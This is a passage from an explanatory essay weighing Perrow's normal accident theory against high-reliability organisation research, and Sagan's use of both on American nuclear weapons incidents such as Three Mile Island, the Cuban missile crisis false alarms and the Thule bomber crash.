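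Leaving the valves on the emergency pumps shut was more clearly a mistake. Perrow replied that the plant had one or two thousand valves, and that operators expected to find one or two in the wrong position now and then. One operator knew of about five such cases in the reactor's short history. Designers can't count on every valve being in the right position, because people sometimes forget.

Perrow's defence of the operators is convincing, since they followed their training and the instruments misled them. But this defence does not yet show that the accident was inevitable, because whoever chose the training and the instruments could have been at fault.

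### The dilemma of authority

Perrow also argued that no organisation could be well suited to run a system that is both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. They need to set the response in advance and have everyone follow it. But when small failures combine in a new way, as they can in a complex system, the people closest to the equipment are the most likely to understand them, so they need the freedom to depart from the plan.

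An organisation can run a dam with central control and a university with decentralised control, but a nuclear plant needs both at once, which Perrow thought might be impossible. He found that managers of risky systems usually chose central control, partly because they liked having it. In June 1980, for example, SAC's duty officer followed fixed instructions and alerted the bomber crews although NORAD saw no launch.

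Perrow thought the only solution was a major redesign that would make the system less efficient. High-reliability researchers later answered that some organisations combine the two kinds of control.

### Which technologies to give up

In the book's last chapter, Perrow compared technologies by how many people an accident might kill and how much it would cost to do without them. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict marine transport and DNA research, and keep and improve others, including chemical plants and aviation. In his encyclopedia entry, he also recommended making risky systems bear the costs of their accidents and moving dangerous plants away from cities.

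Perrow's case for giving up nuclear power needs more than complexity and tight coupling. It also assumes that the worst accident would be catastrophic and that society has a tolerable alternative. In 1981 Perrow pointed out that nuclear plants supplied about 12 percent of American electricity, and that more than twice that amount of capacity stood idle at other power stations most of the time. But he did not count the ordinary harm from running those stations. As Ohio University notes, his definition of high-risk technology left out the pollution and greenhouse gases from burning fossil fuels, because they are not accidents. Anyone deciding whether to close a nuclear plant has to include them, so his case for giving up nuclear power is weaker than his account of how reactors fail.

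### Hopkins on management failure

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins made the most sustained criticism of the theory. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), he argued that the theory applies to very few accidents, that its concepts are too vague to show which ones, and that it is therefore of little use for policy.

Perrow conceded much of the point about numbers. He wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that none of four famous disasters (Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill) was truly a system accident, since designers, managers and workers had all made large and avoidable mistakes. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), by contrast, praised him because the same four disasters had borne out his warnings "perfectly". A theory about rare accidents can still matter if they are the worst ones, but by Perrow's own classification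 the best-known disasters of those years were preventable, which supports Hopkins on policy.

In a second paper, *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), Hopkins also disputed the theory's main example, arguing that ordinary management failures explain the accident, above all the failure to pass on information. This kind of explanation goes back to the British sociologist Barry Turner, who wrote in the 1970s that disasters develop over years while people overlook or misread the signs. Hopkins added that Perrow had wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that a management explanation does this equally well.

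Perrow's own article contains much evidence for Hopkins. Relief valves had failed at least eleven times at other plants. An engineer in Tennessee had described almost the same accident in a report that reached the nuclear regulator in November 1977 and Babcock and Wilcox the following April. Three auxiliary pumps at Three Mile Island had been out of service for two weeks, against federal rules.

Perrow had answered part of this in advance. Utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and nobody could have acted on all of them. Investigators who know how an accident ended can easily pick out the warnings that mattered. This is a fair reply about the engineer's report, which was one document among thousands, but it is much less convincing about a critical valve that kept sticking in the same position.

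Perrow wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that in the purest system accident nobody does anything seriously wrong. In the same entry he remarked that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he believed that one would eventually have happened even if they had. That may be true, but Hopkins is right that Three Mile Island is poor evidence for it, because the company did not make the effort. The accident is still a good illustration of how failures interact.

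### Whether anyone could measure or refute it

Vague concepts make the theory hard to test. Perrow gave lists of signs and examples but no scale for complexity or coupling. In a footnote to his chart, he admitted that he might have judged some systems partly by how often they had accidents. If so, he could not use the chart to explain those accidents. His distinction between incidents and accidents is also hard to apply. When a NORAD chip failed in June 1980, the failure of a single part sounds like an incident, but it disrupted the whole warning system's output, which sounds like an accident.

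*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) compares the chart with safety records. Commercial aircraft are in the dangerous quarter but have very few accidents, and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining and manufacturing are in safer quarters but have many accidents. Part of this comparison does not test Perrow's claim, because he predicted more system accidents, not more accidents of every kind, and he blamed most deaths in mining on component failures. The paper also counts chemical plants as manufacturing, whereas Perrow had put them next to nuclear plants.

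Their objection to rating whole industries is stronger. Engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled to make each design, so two reactors can differ greatly. Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that backup equipment adds complexity and can encourage people to take risks. But they point out that engineers can improve safety in other ways, such as removing the hazard altogether, and that some of these make a system simpler. Perrow came close to this view when he wrote that people might in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable. He doubted that owners would accept the cost, and cited Canada's reactors, which were reportedly safer than American ones but much less efficient.

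Silvast and Kelman (2013) made a more serious criticism in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*. They concluded that Perrow's theory does not appear to be falsifiable, because a system that has run safely for decades might still fail tomorrow. They would still teach it because, even if it is a truism, society does not act as though it were true.

The charge is correct about the claim that an accident will happen sooner or later, but a claim that gives a rate can be tested. Suppose that each reactor of some design has a one in a thousand chance of a system accident in any year. The chance of no such accident in 400 reactor-years is still about 67 percent, so a clean record is weak evidence against that rate. In 4,000 reactor-years the chance falls to about 2 percent, and a clean record would be strong evidence that the rate is lower. In 1981 Perrow expected another sixteen or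 so serious accidents or near accidents at American plants within five years, the same rate as before. Even this is difficult to check without an agreed definition of a near accident.

Before 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would fail together and bring down other systems. Some did fail, but the failures stayed separate. Perrow took this as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought, and that his theory applied best to single systems, such as a plant or an aircraft.

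The fairest test would be to rate individual designs for complexity and coupling before looking up their accidents. Perrow called for research of this kind in his footnote. Wolf and Berniker attempted it for the petroleum industry in 1999, and Perrow thought their results supported him, though he was not a neutral judge.

These objections refute the claim that accidents are inevitable across whole industries. The two properties are still reasons to expect trouble from a particular design, and Leveson and colleagues call Perrow's identification of them substantial and important. His account of the control room also holds whether or not Three Mile Island was a normal accident in his sense. Surfing Complexity's *Normal incidents* (2023) points out that investigators tend to assume an abnormal event must have an abnormal cause, so they look for the person who did something unusual. But the operators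 who cut back the water at Three Mile Island were doing what they had been trained to do.

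## The case that organisations can run dangerous technology with few accidents

Perrow studied accidents to find their causes. In 1984, the year his book appeared, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did hazardous work every day but had few accidents, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. They were Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown for the US Marine Corps; Gene Rochlin, a physicist; and Karlene Roberts, a psychologist. They called their subjects high-reliability organisations and argued that people can organise dangerous work so well that serious accidents become much rarer than Perrow's theory suggests.

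### How the group worked

The group chose to study air traffic control, a Californian utility's power grid, and flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. It later added the utility's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were little use, because nobody had studied such places closely enough to know what to ask. The researchers watched people work instead. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, says they went to sea for five to ten days at a time over three years. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third was in the tower, learning how to launch and recover aircraft.

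An investigator who starts from a disaster finds confusing alarms, broken rules and ignored memos, but can't easily tell how often the same things happened on uneventful days. The Berkeley group observed uneventful days, so it could see how people caught mistakes before those mistakes did harm.

### Flight operations at sea

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) reported on the aircraft carriers USS Enterprise and USS Carl Vinson, which they had followed from training off California to the South China Sea. One officer told them to imagine San Francisco airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side. The officer added that aircraft refuel with their engines running, live bombs are scattered around, and half the 20-year-olds in the crew have never seen an aircraft close up.

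Half of a carrier's officers left each year, and after about 40 months almost the whole crew had changed. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, preserved much of the knowledge as they moved between similar ships. Training was continuous, and nearly everybody was teaching one job while learning another. The researchers came to think the turnover helped. People in a stable workplace can grow complacent, but new officers on a carrier kept questioning procedures that the chiefs defended, so the crew re-examined even routine steps. However, newcomers also caused confusion, and the ship often lost people's improvements when they left.

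The ship formally had a steep hierarchy, but during flight operations people of different ranks worked more like colleagues. Even the most junior sailor on the deck had a duty to halt flight operations immediately, without asking anyone, if he saw a danger. His superiors might criticise his judgement later, but they did not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him publicly if he was right. Officers planned the next day's flights by arguing with each other, and a superior gave a direct order only in the rare case of deadlock.

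The crew also checked each other's work constantly. The best example is the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. Four engines control the cables, and each must be set for the weight and speed of the next aircraft. Too heavy a setting can pull out the aircraft's tailhook, and too light a setting can let it roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams set the engines by hand in separate compartments, so one team's mistake did not spread to the others. As many as a dozen people around the ship listened in and reacted to anything that did not fit the routine. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 arrested landings on the Enterprise, which took about a million settings, and no aircraft was recorded as lost because of a setting error.

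The Enterprise got through a million settings without a serious error. A ship that averaged three such errors per million settings would have only about a 5 percent chance of doing that, so the Enterprise's true rate was probably lower. Experienced crew members thought the whole American fleet had made six or seven such errors in 20 years, and the researchers estimated a rate of about one in a million. That estimate relies on people's memories. The Navy also kept no record of wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody could count how often a landing had depended on the last check.

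This performance was easy to damage. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise in mid-ocean, and the researchers saw greater risks to people and equipment. The Enterprise ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego, perhaps partly because the Navy had combined two exercises into one. Roberts noted that officers ran the navigation bridge more formally than the flight deck, and thought that the bridge would also benefit from a rule letting anyone call a halt. The group's findings were therefore about flight operations, not the whole ship, and Roberts later acknowledged that all its original cases were parts of larger organisations.

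### An answer to Perrow's dilemma

Perrow argued that a complex and tightly coupled system needs central control and local freedom at once, and that perhaps no organisation can provide both. The Navy seems to manage it on its carriers by exercising much of its central control in advance, through ranks, rules and training that give thousands of people the same idea of how a safe landing should go. They can then act independently but consistently. Senior officers watch, and intervene only when they see something about to go wrong. Roberts reports that decisions followed the hierarchy in routine work, but moved to the people with the most expertise, whatever their rank, when the tempo rose or an emergency began.

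This works well on a flight deck, but Leveson and colleagues point out that the junior sailor can only stop a landing, which is almost always safe because there is usually little other traffic near the ship. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A pilot in that position needs to know what the rest of the system is doing.

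The operators at Three Mile Island had no option that was clearly safe, and their shared training misled them. A culture that gets people to act alike can lead them all to make the same mistake if its assumptions are wrong.

### Five habits

The organisational theorist Karl Weick soon joined the Berkeley researchers. In 1999 he, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarised the findings as five habits. The descriptions in the table follow the computer scientist Dietterich's summary in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), and the examples come from the carrier study.

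| Habit | What people do | Example from the carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study every known failure and near-miss, encourage reports of mistakes, and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough | Listeners follow each landing and react to any departure from the routine |
| Reluctance to simplify | Bring in people with different training, who will interpret the same event differently and challenge each other | New officers dispute procedures with long-serving chiefs |
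| Attention to operations | Keep a small group that always knows the state of the system and asks whether its known inputs explain its behaviour | In the centre that directs combat, several people are "just watching" |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise dealing with surprises, forming new teams and combining familiar actions in new ways | Crews hold drills with simulated casualties on the bridge, and most officers can do several jobs |
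| Deference to expertise | Let the person with the relevant knowledge decide, whatever their rank | The most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations |

All five are meant to help people notice early when events depart from what they expected, and respond before the trouble spreads. The blog post *High reliability organizations* gives the loss of the space shuttle Columbia as an example of simplifying too readily. Managers dismissed evidence that foam had struck the shuttle during lift-off because they classed the impact with many earlier debris strikes.

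Dietterich calls the fifth habit "under-specification of structures", which covers how information flows as well as who can decide. People send news of an anomaly throughout the organisation, hoping it will reach someone who understands it. This might have helped at Babcock and Wilcox, where the memo about the earlier accident at Davis-Besse stalled. But the nuclear regulator already had more reports than it could act on, and spreading every report more widely would have made the important ones harder to pick out.

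The theory that these five habits prevent accidents is difficult to test. After almost any accident, an investigator can find somebody who overlooked a signal and conclude that the organisation was not attentive enough. If researchers count every accident as proof of inattention, they cannot refute the theory. Silvast and Kelman made the same criticism of Perrow. The blog post suggests judging organisations on the habits before anything serious goes wrong. It also points out that Weick and Sutcliffe's later advice to managers does not highlight some measures that other writers consider essential, such as a safety executive independent of production.

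### The conditions for high reliability

The Berkeley group did not claim that every organisation could work this way. Bourrier stresses that the original definition depended on society as much as on the organisation, because the public had to insist on operation without failures. The group never counted NASA as a high-reliability organisation. Roberts reprints criteria that Rochlin drew up in 1993, which say that a high-reliability organisation avoids learning its main task by trial and error, "for fear that the first error will be the last trial". It must also perform both well and safely to keep its licence to operate, and it cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more output.

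People in these organisations also had to understand their technology. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini wrote in 1991, as quoted by Leveson and colleagues, that these workers "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Their technical processes were fairly stable, and constant practice kept their skills fresh. On a busy day, a carrier's crew might set the arresting-gear engines up to a thousand times.

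Leaders had to put avoiding serious failures first, say so consistently, and pay for it. Rochlin and colleagues told the Navy that safe operation required a minimum budget, with enough time at sea and enough experienced chiefs. They worried that the Navy's "can-do" spirit made officers reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready.

Organisations need a long time to meet these conditions. Flight Safety Australia reports that 776 US naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These totals partly depend on how much the Navy flew, but a fall this large suggests real improvement. Much of that improvement came from learning from accidents. Rochlin and colleagues described the Navy's written procedures as a book of historical errors, and expected the Soviet navy to lose lives as it learned to operate its first large carrier. The US Navy could survive its accidents and learn from them,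 but an organisation whose first serious failure would be a nuclear war cannot learn in the same way.

### Whether the cases prove the point

The group chose organisations that already performed well, and Roberts concedes that most research in the field still selects its cases by the outcome it is supposed to explain. Choosing cases this way is reasonable for testing the claim that accidents are inevitable in a certain kind of system, since a few good exceptions would count against it. But to show that constant training or overlapping checks caused the good record, researchers would have to compare these organisations with similar ones that had more accidents, because those might have had the same practices.

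Leveson and colleagues doubt that the cases are exceptions to Perrow's theory. Controllers had made air traffic control less tightly coupled, as Perrow noted, and aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert flights. If both systems are loosely coupled, Perrow would not have predicted many system accidents in them. They are still useful examples of how people can make a system safer by loosening its coupling.

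Scott Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* presented the two theories as rivals, with Perrow as the pessimist and the Berkeley group as the optimists. La Porte and Rochlin replied in a journal exchange in 1994. According to Bourrier, La Porte denied that the theories competed and described the group's research as a follow-up to Perrow's. Rochlin had already written that the name "high-reliability organisation" was unfortunate because it implied an absolute standard of performance. He thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. Perrow did not accept that the group's work continued his own, and he suspected that the researchers had lost their objectivity by spending so long with the organisations they studied.

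The suspicion has some basis. The carrier article calls the Navy "our gracious host" and uses the crew's own estimate of serious errors. But it also reports the grounding and the harm done by shortened training, which the Navy had little reason to publicise.

La Porte's reply is a good defence of the research as a description of how some organisations work. If the group was only asking how organisations keep accidents rare, it was sensible to choose successful ones. But the reply also concedes that the research has limited use as advice, because a description of successful organisations is not evidence that others would become safe by copying them. Rochlin later wrote that improving the organisations had not been the purpose of the work, although the carrier article did advise the Navy on budgets and training.

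### Reliable work and rare disasters

Leveson and colleagues also object that the theory equates reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander had reliable parts but still crashed. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced stray signals, as engineers expected. The software treated these as a sign of landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. Overlapping checks like those on the arresting gear catch people who depart from the correct procedure, but they do not help when everyone follows a procedure that is wrong.

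A carrier's safety can also conflict with its readiness for war. It would have fewer accidents if only its best pilots landed, slowly and in good weather, but its crew would then be poorly prepared to fight. Leveson and colleagues note that the researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when crews could cancel flights without serious consequences. In wartime the safety of the ship and its aircraft might no longer come first. Rochlin and colleagues partly recognised this difference, and wrote that a ship needs different kinds of redundancy to keep fighting after damage than to keep its daily work safe.

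The same caution applies to the officers of the American warning network. Their constant practice with doubtful sensor readings is weak evidence of how they would have judged an alarm in a crisis.

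## Sagan's test of both theories on American nuclear weapons

For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan searched formerly classified archives to learn how American nuclear forces had behaved in crises and on ordinary days. The United States had kept these forces ready for decades without an accidental war or nuclear explosion. He asked whether good organisation explained this record, as the high-reliability researchers would suggest, or whether the forces had come closer to disaster than the record showed.

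### How Sagan set up the test

Sagan began by working out what each side should expect to find. *High reliability organizations* lists the optimists' expectations as he described them. He based the pessimists' expectations on Perrow and on other theorists who study conflict inside organisations.

| Subject | What the optimists expected | What the pessimists expected |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' priorities | Leaders who put safety first can get everyone else to do the same | Safety competes with other aims, and each unit looks after its own interests |
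| Redundancy | Independent backups make the whole system more reliable than its parts | Backups add interactions, hide faults and tempt people to take risks |
| Culture and training | Shared values, constant practice and local authority produce the right response to danger | Nobody can practise for a situation that nobody has imagined |
| Learning | People study accidents and near-misses and correct the causes | People who fear blame conceal their mistakes or explain them away |

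Sagan thought nuclear weapons should be an easy case for the optimists. Leaders cared more about preventing an accidental war than about almost anything else, and everyone in the force would suffer if they failed. SAC had ample money, strict discipline and intensively trained staff. If the optimists were wrong even here, they would probably be wrong about poorer and less disciplined organisations too. Sagan reasoned the same way in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995, later revised), his debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. There he called the United States "a tough test" of his own pessimism, because its professional military was under strong civilian control.

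American nuclear weapons were in one respect a harder test for the Berkeley researchers' theory than Sagan allowed, because the theory made constant practice a condition of high reliability and nobody could practise a nuclear crisis with the other side taking part. Failures in a crisis are therefore good evidence that money and discipline are not enough, but weaker evidence against the researchers' full list of conditions.

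### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for two weeks the two countries were close to war. American forces went to DEFCON 3, on a readiness scale that runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 for war, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) then went to DEFCON 2. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, describes the mishaps that followed in a list that uses Sagan's account wherever sources differ.

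Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases in the area. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the klaxon for launching nuclear-armed interceptors. The pilots knew nobody would hold a drill at DEFCON 3, so they believed war had begun. Staff at Volk Field contacted Duluth and learned of the mistake as the aircraft were starting down the runway. Someone raced out in a car and signalled to the pilots to stop.

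Perrow's theory explains the beginning of this episode well. The linked alarms were supposed to spread a warning quickly, but they interacted with a wiring mistake at another base. Because drills were banned, the pilots had no reason to think this was one. The optimists could point to the ending, when people at Volk Field checked the alarm and improvised a way to stop the aircraft. The danger was also limited, since interceptors are for shooting down aircraft and their take-off would not have been an attack on the Soviet Union.

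At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, crews fitted nuclear warheads to all the long-range missiles except one, which they were due to test that week. They followed their routine and launched it on schedule at 4 a.m. on 26 October, without further orders from Washington. Soviet observers may well have known about the warheads, but they could not have known that this launch was only a test. Although American leaders wanted to avoid provoking Moscow, no person or safeguard stopped the launch. The Soviet Union did not react.

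That afternoon another test missile, launched from Florida, worried the operators of a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, until they had plotted its course. Commanders then ordered that radar sites receive advance notice of test launches. They had learned quickly from a near-miss, as the optimists would expect, but their order covered only test launches.

Two days later, just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, the Moorestown operators were running a tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. They became confused and told NORAD that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. NORAD alerted its whole command. No explosion followed, and Moorestown then reported the reason for the false alarm. Overlapping radars that should have confirmed or contradicted the report were not operating. The office that normally told the radar operators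 about passing satellites was busy with other crisis work.

That evening, operators at a new radar in Laredo, Texas, mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown, which it considered more reliable, and Moorestown did not correct the mistake. NORAD again waited, heard of no impact, and dismissed the warning.

The Moorestown alarm is the best evidence for Perrow's theory among the crisis cases. A tape, a satellite and two missing checks combined in a way that nobody had planned for, and the crisis had removed at least one of the checks. NORAD learned that the warning was false by waiting to see whether the reported missile landed. Officers could wait when the report was of one missile aimed near Tampa, but a report of hundreds would have put them under far more pressure to act before impact.

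At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, crews hurried the first Minuteman missiles into service without the normal handover procedures and safety checks. They would normally have kept the launch-enabling equipment and codes in separate storage, but no armed guards were available to escort them. The crews therefore put both in the silo, where one operator could physically have launched an armed missile. Nobody tried to, and the crews repeatedly took missiles off alert to correct faults. The crews gave up the safeguard of separate storage on purpose, so this was not the start of a normal accident. It supports Sagan's other point, that safety competes with readiness even in an organisation whose leaders fear an accident above all.

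Local commanders also raised their forces' readiness on their own authority. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and NATO's supreme commander agreed not to put NATO on alert, to avoid provoking the Soviet Union. Several of the supreme commander's subordinates ordered alerts anyway. The head of Britain's Bomber Command extended an exercise and later brought his nuclear forces to 15 minutes' readiness, without authority from Macmillan or the defence minister. The Berkeley researchers valued local authority because it lets people on the spot prevent an accident. In this crisis, commanders' use of that authority could have made Soviet intelligence think that NATO was preparing for war.

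The optimists could claim one large success, because SAC's bombers flew about 20 million miles on airborne alert that autumn without a reported accident.

### The bomber near Thule

In 1961 a bomber already in the air helped SAC dismiss a false alarm. On 24 November SAC lost all contact with NORAD and the early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland, in Alaska and in England. The telephone and telegraph lines supposedly followed independent routes, so SAC's commander had to consider that either an attack or an unlikely coincidence had cut them all. SAC alerted its American bases, and bomber crews started their engines. A B-52 flying near Thule then reached the radar station by radio and reported that nothing had happened. All the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

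By 1968 officers in the United States had three ways to tell whether Thule had come under attack. They could contact the base by radio, either directly or through a B-52 flying nearby. They also had a bomb alarm, a sensor near the base that would send a red signal if it detected the flash of a nuclear explosion.

On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the B-52. The crew had to bail out before they could contact SAC's headquarters, and the empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed on the ice seven miles offshore. Its fuel and the conventional explosives in its nuclear weapons exploded, but there was no nuclear explosion. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, designers could not then rule out that an accident involving the conventional explosives would cause a nuclear explosion.

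A nuclear explosion could have turned the bomb alarm red and cut both radio links. Officers in the United States would have seen what looked like an attack on the base and the bomber. Few would have guessed that the bomber had caused all three signals, especially since the map of bomber routes that the president had approved showed no routes near Thule.

Sagan considered this the clearest example of a safeguard creating the danger it was supposed to reduce. SAC used the aircraft to help rule out false alarms, but a nuclear explosion of the weapons on board could have caused a very convincing one. The case is strong evidence that the planners had missed a flaw, but weaker evidence that war was close, because no nuclear explosion occurred. Even if one had, the other radars would presumably have shown no missiles, and a president would still have had to order retaliation.

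The bomb alarms could also fail by themselves. During a power cut in the north-eastern United States in November 1965, they should have shown yellow, the signal for a lost connection, but faulty circuits made two of them, in different cities, show red. The government's emergency planning office went on full alert, though apparently the military did not.

### Sagan's reading of 1979 and 1980

Sagan treated NORAD's later false warnings as normal accidents in a complex system. According to the National Security Archive, he shared Borning and Wright's worries about a false warning coinciding with a political crisis or a real Soviet missile test.

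The simulated attack of November 1979 supports Sagan's doubts about how well organisations learn from their mistakes. A test had interfered with live warnings at Moorestown in 1962, yet 17 years later NORAD was still running tests on a system that officers relied on for real warnings. It got a separate test facility only after the 1979 alarm. But the case supports the optimists' argument for redundancy, because officers checked the satellites and radars and quickly found that neither had detected anything.

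The June 1980 alarms fit Perrow's definition less well, since they came from one failed chip and a badly designed message. The design let a single fault produce false displays at several command posts, which fits Sagan's argument about organisations better. But NORAD had learned something from the previous November and launched no interceptors this time.

### How an added safeguard can cause an accident

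Sagan developed his argument about redundancy after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that more guards might make the sites less secure. Long extracts in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* describe three ways an extra safeguard can do harm.

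The first is that the extra part may disable the others. Sagan's example is an aircraft on which 40 percent of engine failures, such as fires, also destroy the remaining engines. If the aircraft can fly on any one engine, a second engine lowers the risk of a crash by about a fifth, because it covers the milder failures. A third engine adds more risk than it removes, and makes the aircraft less safe than it would be with one. Boeing used this kind of calculation when it chose two engines for its 777. Nobody has good figures for such rare events in complicated organisations, so it is unclear when to stop adding safeguards.

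Backups can also hide faults, because people have little reason to look for a broken part while the system keeps working. SAC's lines appeared to be separate until the relay station's failure showed that they were not.

The second danger is that people, unlike spare valves, may work less carefully when they know they have backup. A guard, for example, may expect the other guards to notice an intruder. Sagan called this "social shirking". It could also happen when staff at several command posts watch for missiles and trust one another to catch mistakes. Moorestown did not correct Laredo's false report, though the reason may have been confusion rather than shirking.

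Sagan called the third danger overcompensation, meaning that people who feel safer take greater risks. After laws required child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles, more children were poisoned, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened both of the rubber rings that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. The second ring was a backup to the first. The night before the launch, engineers warned that the cold might stop the first ring from sealing. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster had supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring.

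Other writers had blamed pressure to launch, or a culture that had come to accept small departures from the design as normal. The managers' statements show that the backup reassured them, so Sagan's explanation is probably partly right. It doesn't rule out the other explanations, since people under pressure to launch would also welcome a reason to feel safe.

Sagan applied the same idea to countries with new nuclear arsenals. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* he favoured sharing American safety technology with them, but worried that they might then believe they could safely keep large forces on high alert.

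Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had warned that extra guards could do harm but had not shown that they would. The result depended on Sagan's assumed numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each new guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are about 84 percent effective, five are about 56 percent effective, and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level. The force then improves up to five guards, when it is about 92 percent effective, and declines only slowly after that. With a reduction of 5 percent, it approaches 100 percent and stays there.

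Bunn also described how extra guards help each other. Some guards at American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight. It could also assign two people to each critical task, so that one traitor could not act alone. Bunn suggested using mock attacks to measure how real forces performed.

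Later work has not settled the question. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a site with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three dangers. But he built the simulation from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows only that they are coherent, not how real guards behave. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, agreed that backups rarely fail independently, but found that adding one generally still makes a system less likely to fail. Sagan later said in a talk at Stanford, transcribed in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), that his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good evidence existed on insider threats.

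Bunn's criticism means that Sagan's cases cannot support a general rule against backups, although it does not affect Thule or the relay station, where the shared weakness was real. Engineers and commanders have to look for the particular way a new safeguard might fail together with the old ones or cause a new kind of accident.

### Why organisations learned so little

Perrow explained accidents mainly by complexity and tight coupling. In *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract about his own research, Sagan added a third condition, that the members of an organisation have narrow interests, which restrict what it can learn from accidents and near-misses.

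One reason is fear of blame. People who report mistakes may damage their own careers and their units' reputations, and the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation suspects that this kept many American false alarms from becoming known. Senior officials have similar incentives. Sagan observed that they blamed the warnings of 1979 and 1980 on a cheap chip or on someone who had loaded the wrong tape, and had persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof". These explanations suited them because, as Perrow had argued about Three Mile Island, they avoided questioning the design of the whole system.

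Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders cannot check an account and correct it. On 24 October 1962 a Soviet spacecraft exploded in orbit. The British astronomer Bernard Lovell wrote in 1968 that the explosion had led the United States to believe a massive missile attack was under way. NORAD's logs for those days were still secret when the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation compiled its list, so outsiders could not tell whether Lovell was right.

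Rivalry can also stop useful criticism. In the mid-1950s SAC planned to send its bombers to overseas bases in a crisis, where a Soviet first strike could easily have destroyed them. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, pointed this out, but SAC's officers resisted because they feared outside interference and embarrassment before Congress. The plans changed only after the analysts bypassed these officers and briefed senior Air Force leaders.

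Rivalry between the two countries had a similar effect. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, found this language gratuitously insulting and was disturbed by his own side's complacency about false alerts.

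Even when commanders recognised a danger, they could be too slow to correct it. In August 1962 the crew of a nuclear-armed B-52 made a navigation error and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace. SAC decided to use a less provocative route but had not issued the orders by October, so its bombers flew the old route day and night throughout the Cuban missile crisis.

An American U-2 spy plane also strayed into Soviet airspace that August. During the crisis, pilots had orders to stay at least 100 miles away. But on the night of 26 October, one flew a new route over the North Pole, where he could check his position only by the stars. The northern lights spoiled his readings, and he ended up over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off with orders to shoot him down, and American fighters went to escort him home. The American fighters carried nuclear missiles that any of their pilots could have fired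 on his own judgement, but nobody on either side fired.

Organisations did learn from some of these events, as the repairs at the radar sites and at NORAD show. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* Sagan wrote that organisations tend to learn only after failures, because they see little reason to change what seems to be working. The cases support this, though a false alarm was sometimes enough of a failure to prompt a repair. But the repairs were narrow, and the order about test launches did nothing to prevent the next false alarm at the same radar.

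### How far the evidence goes

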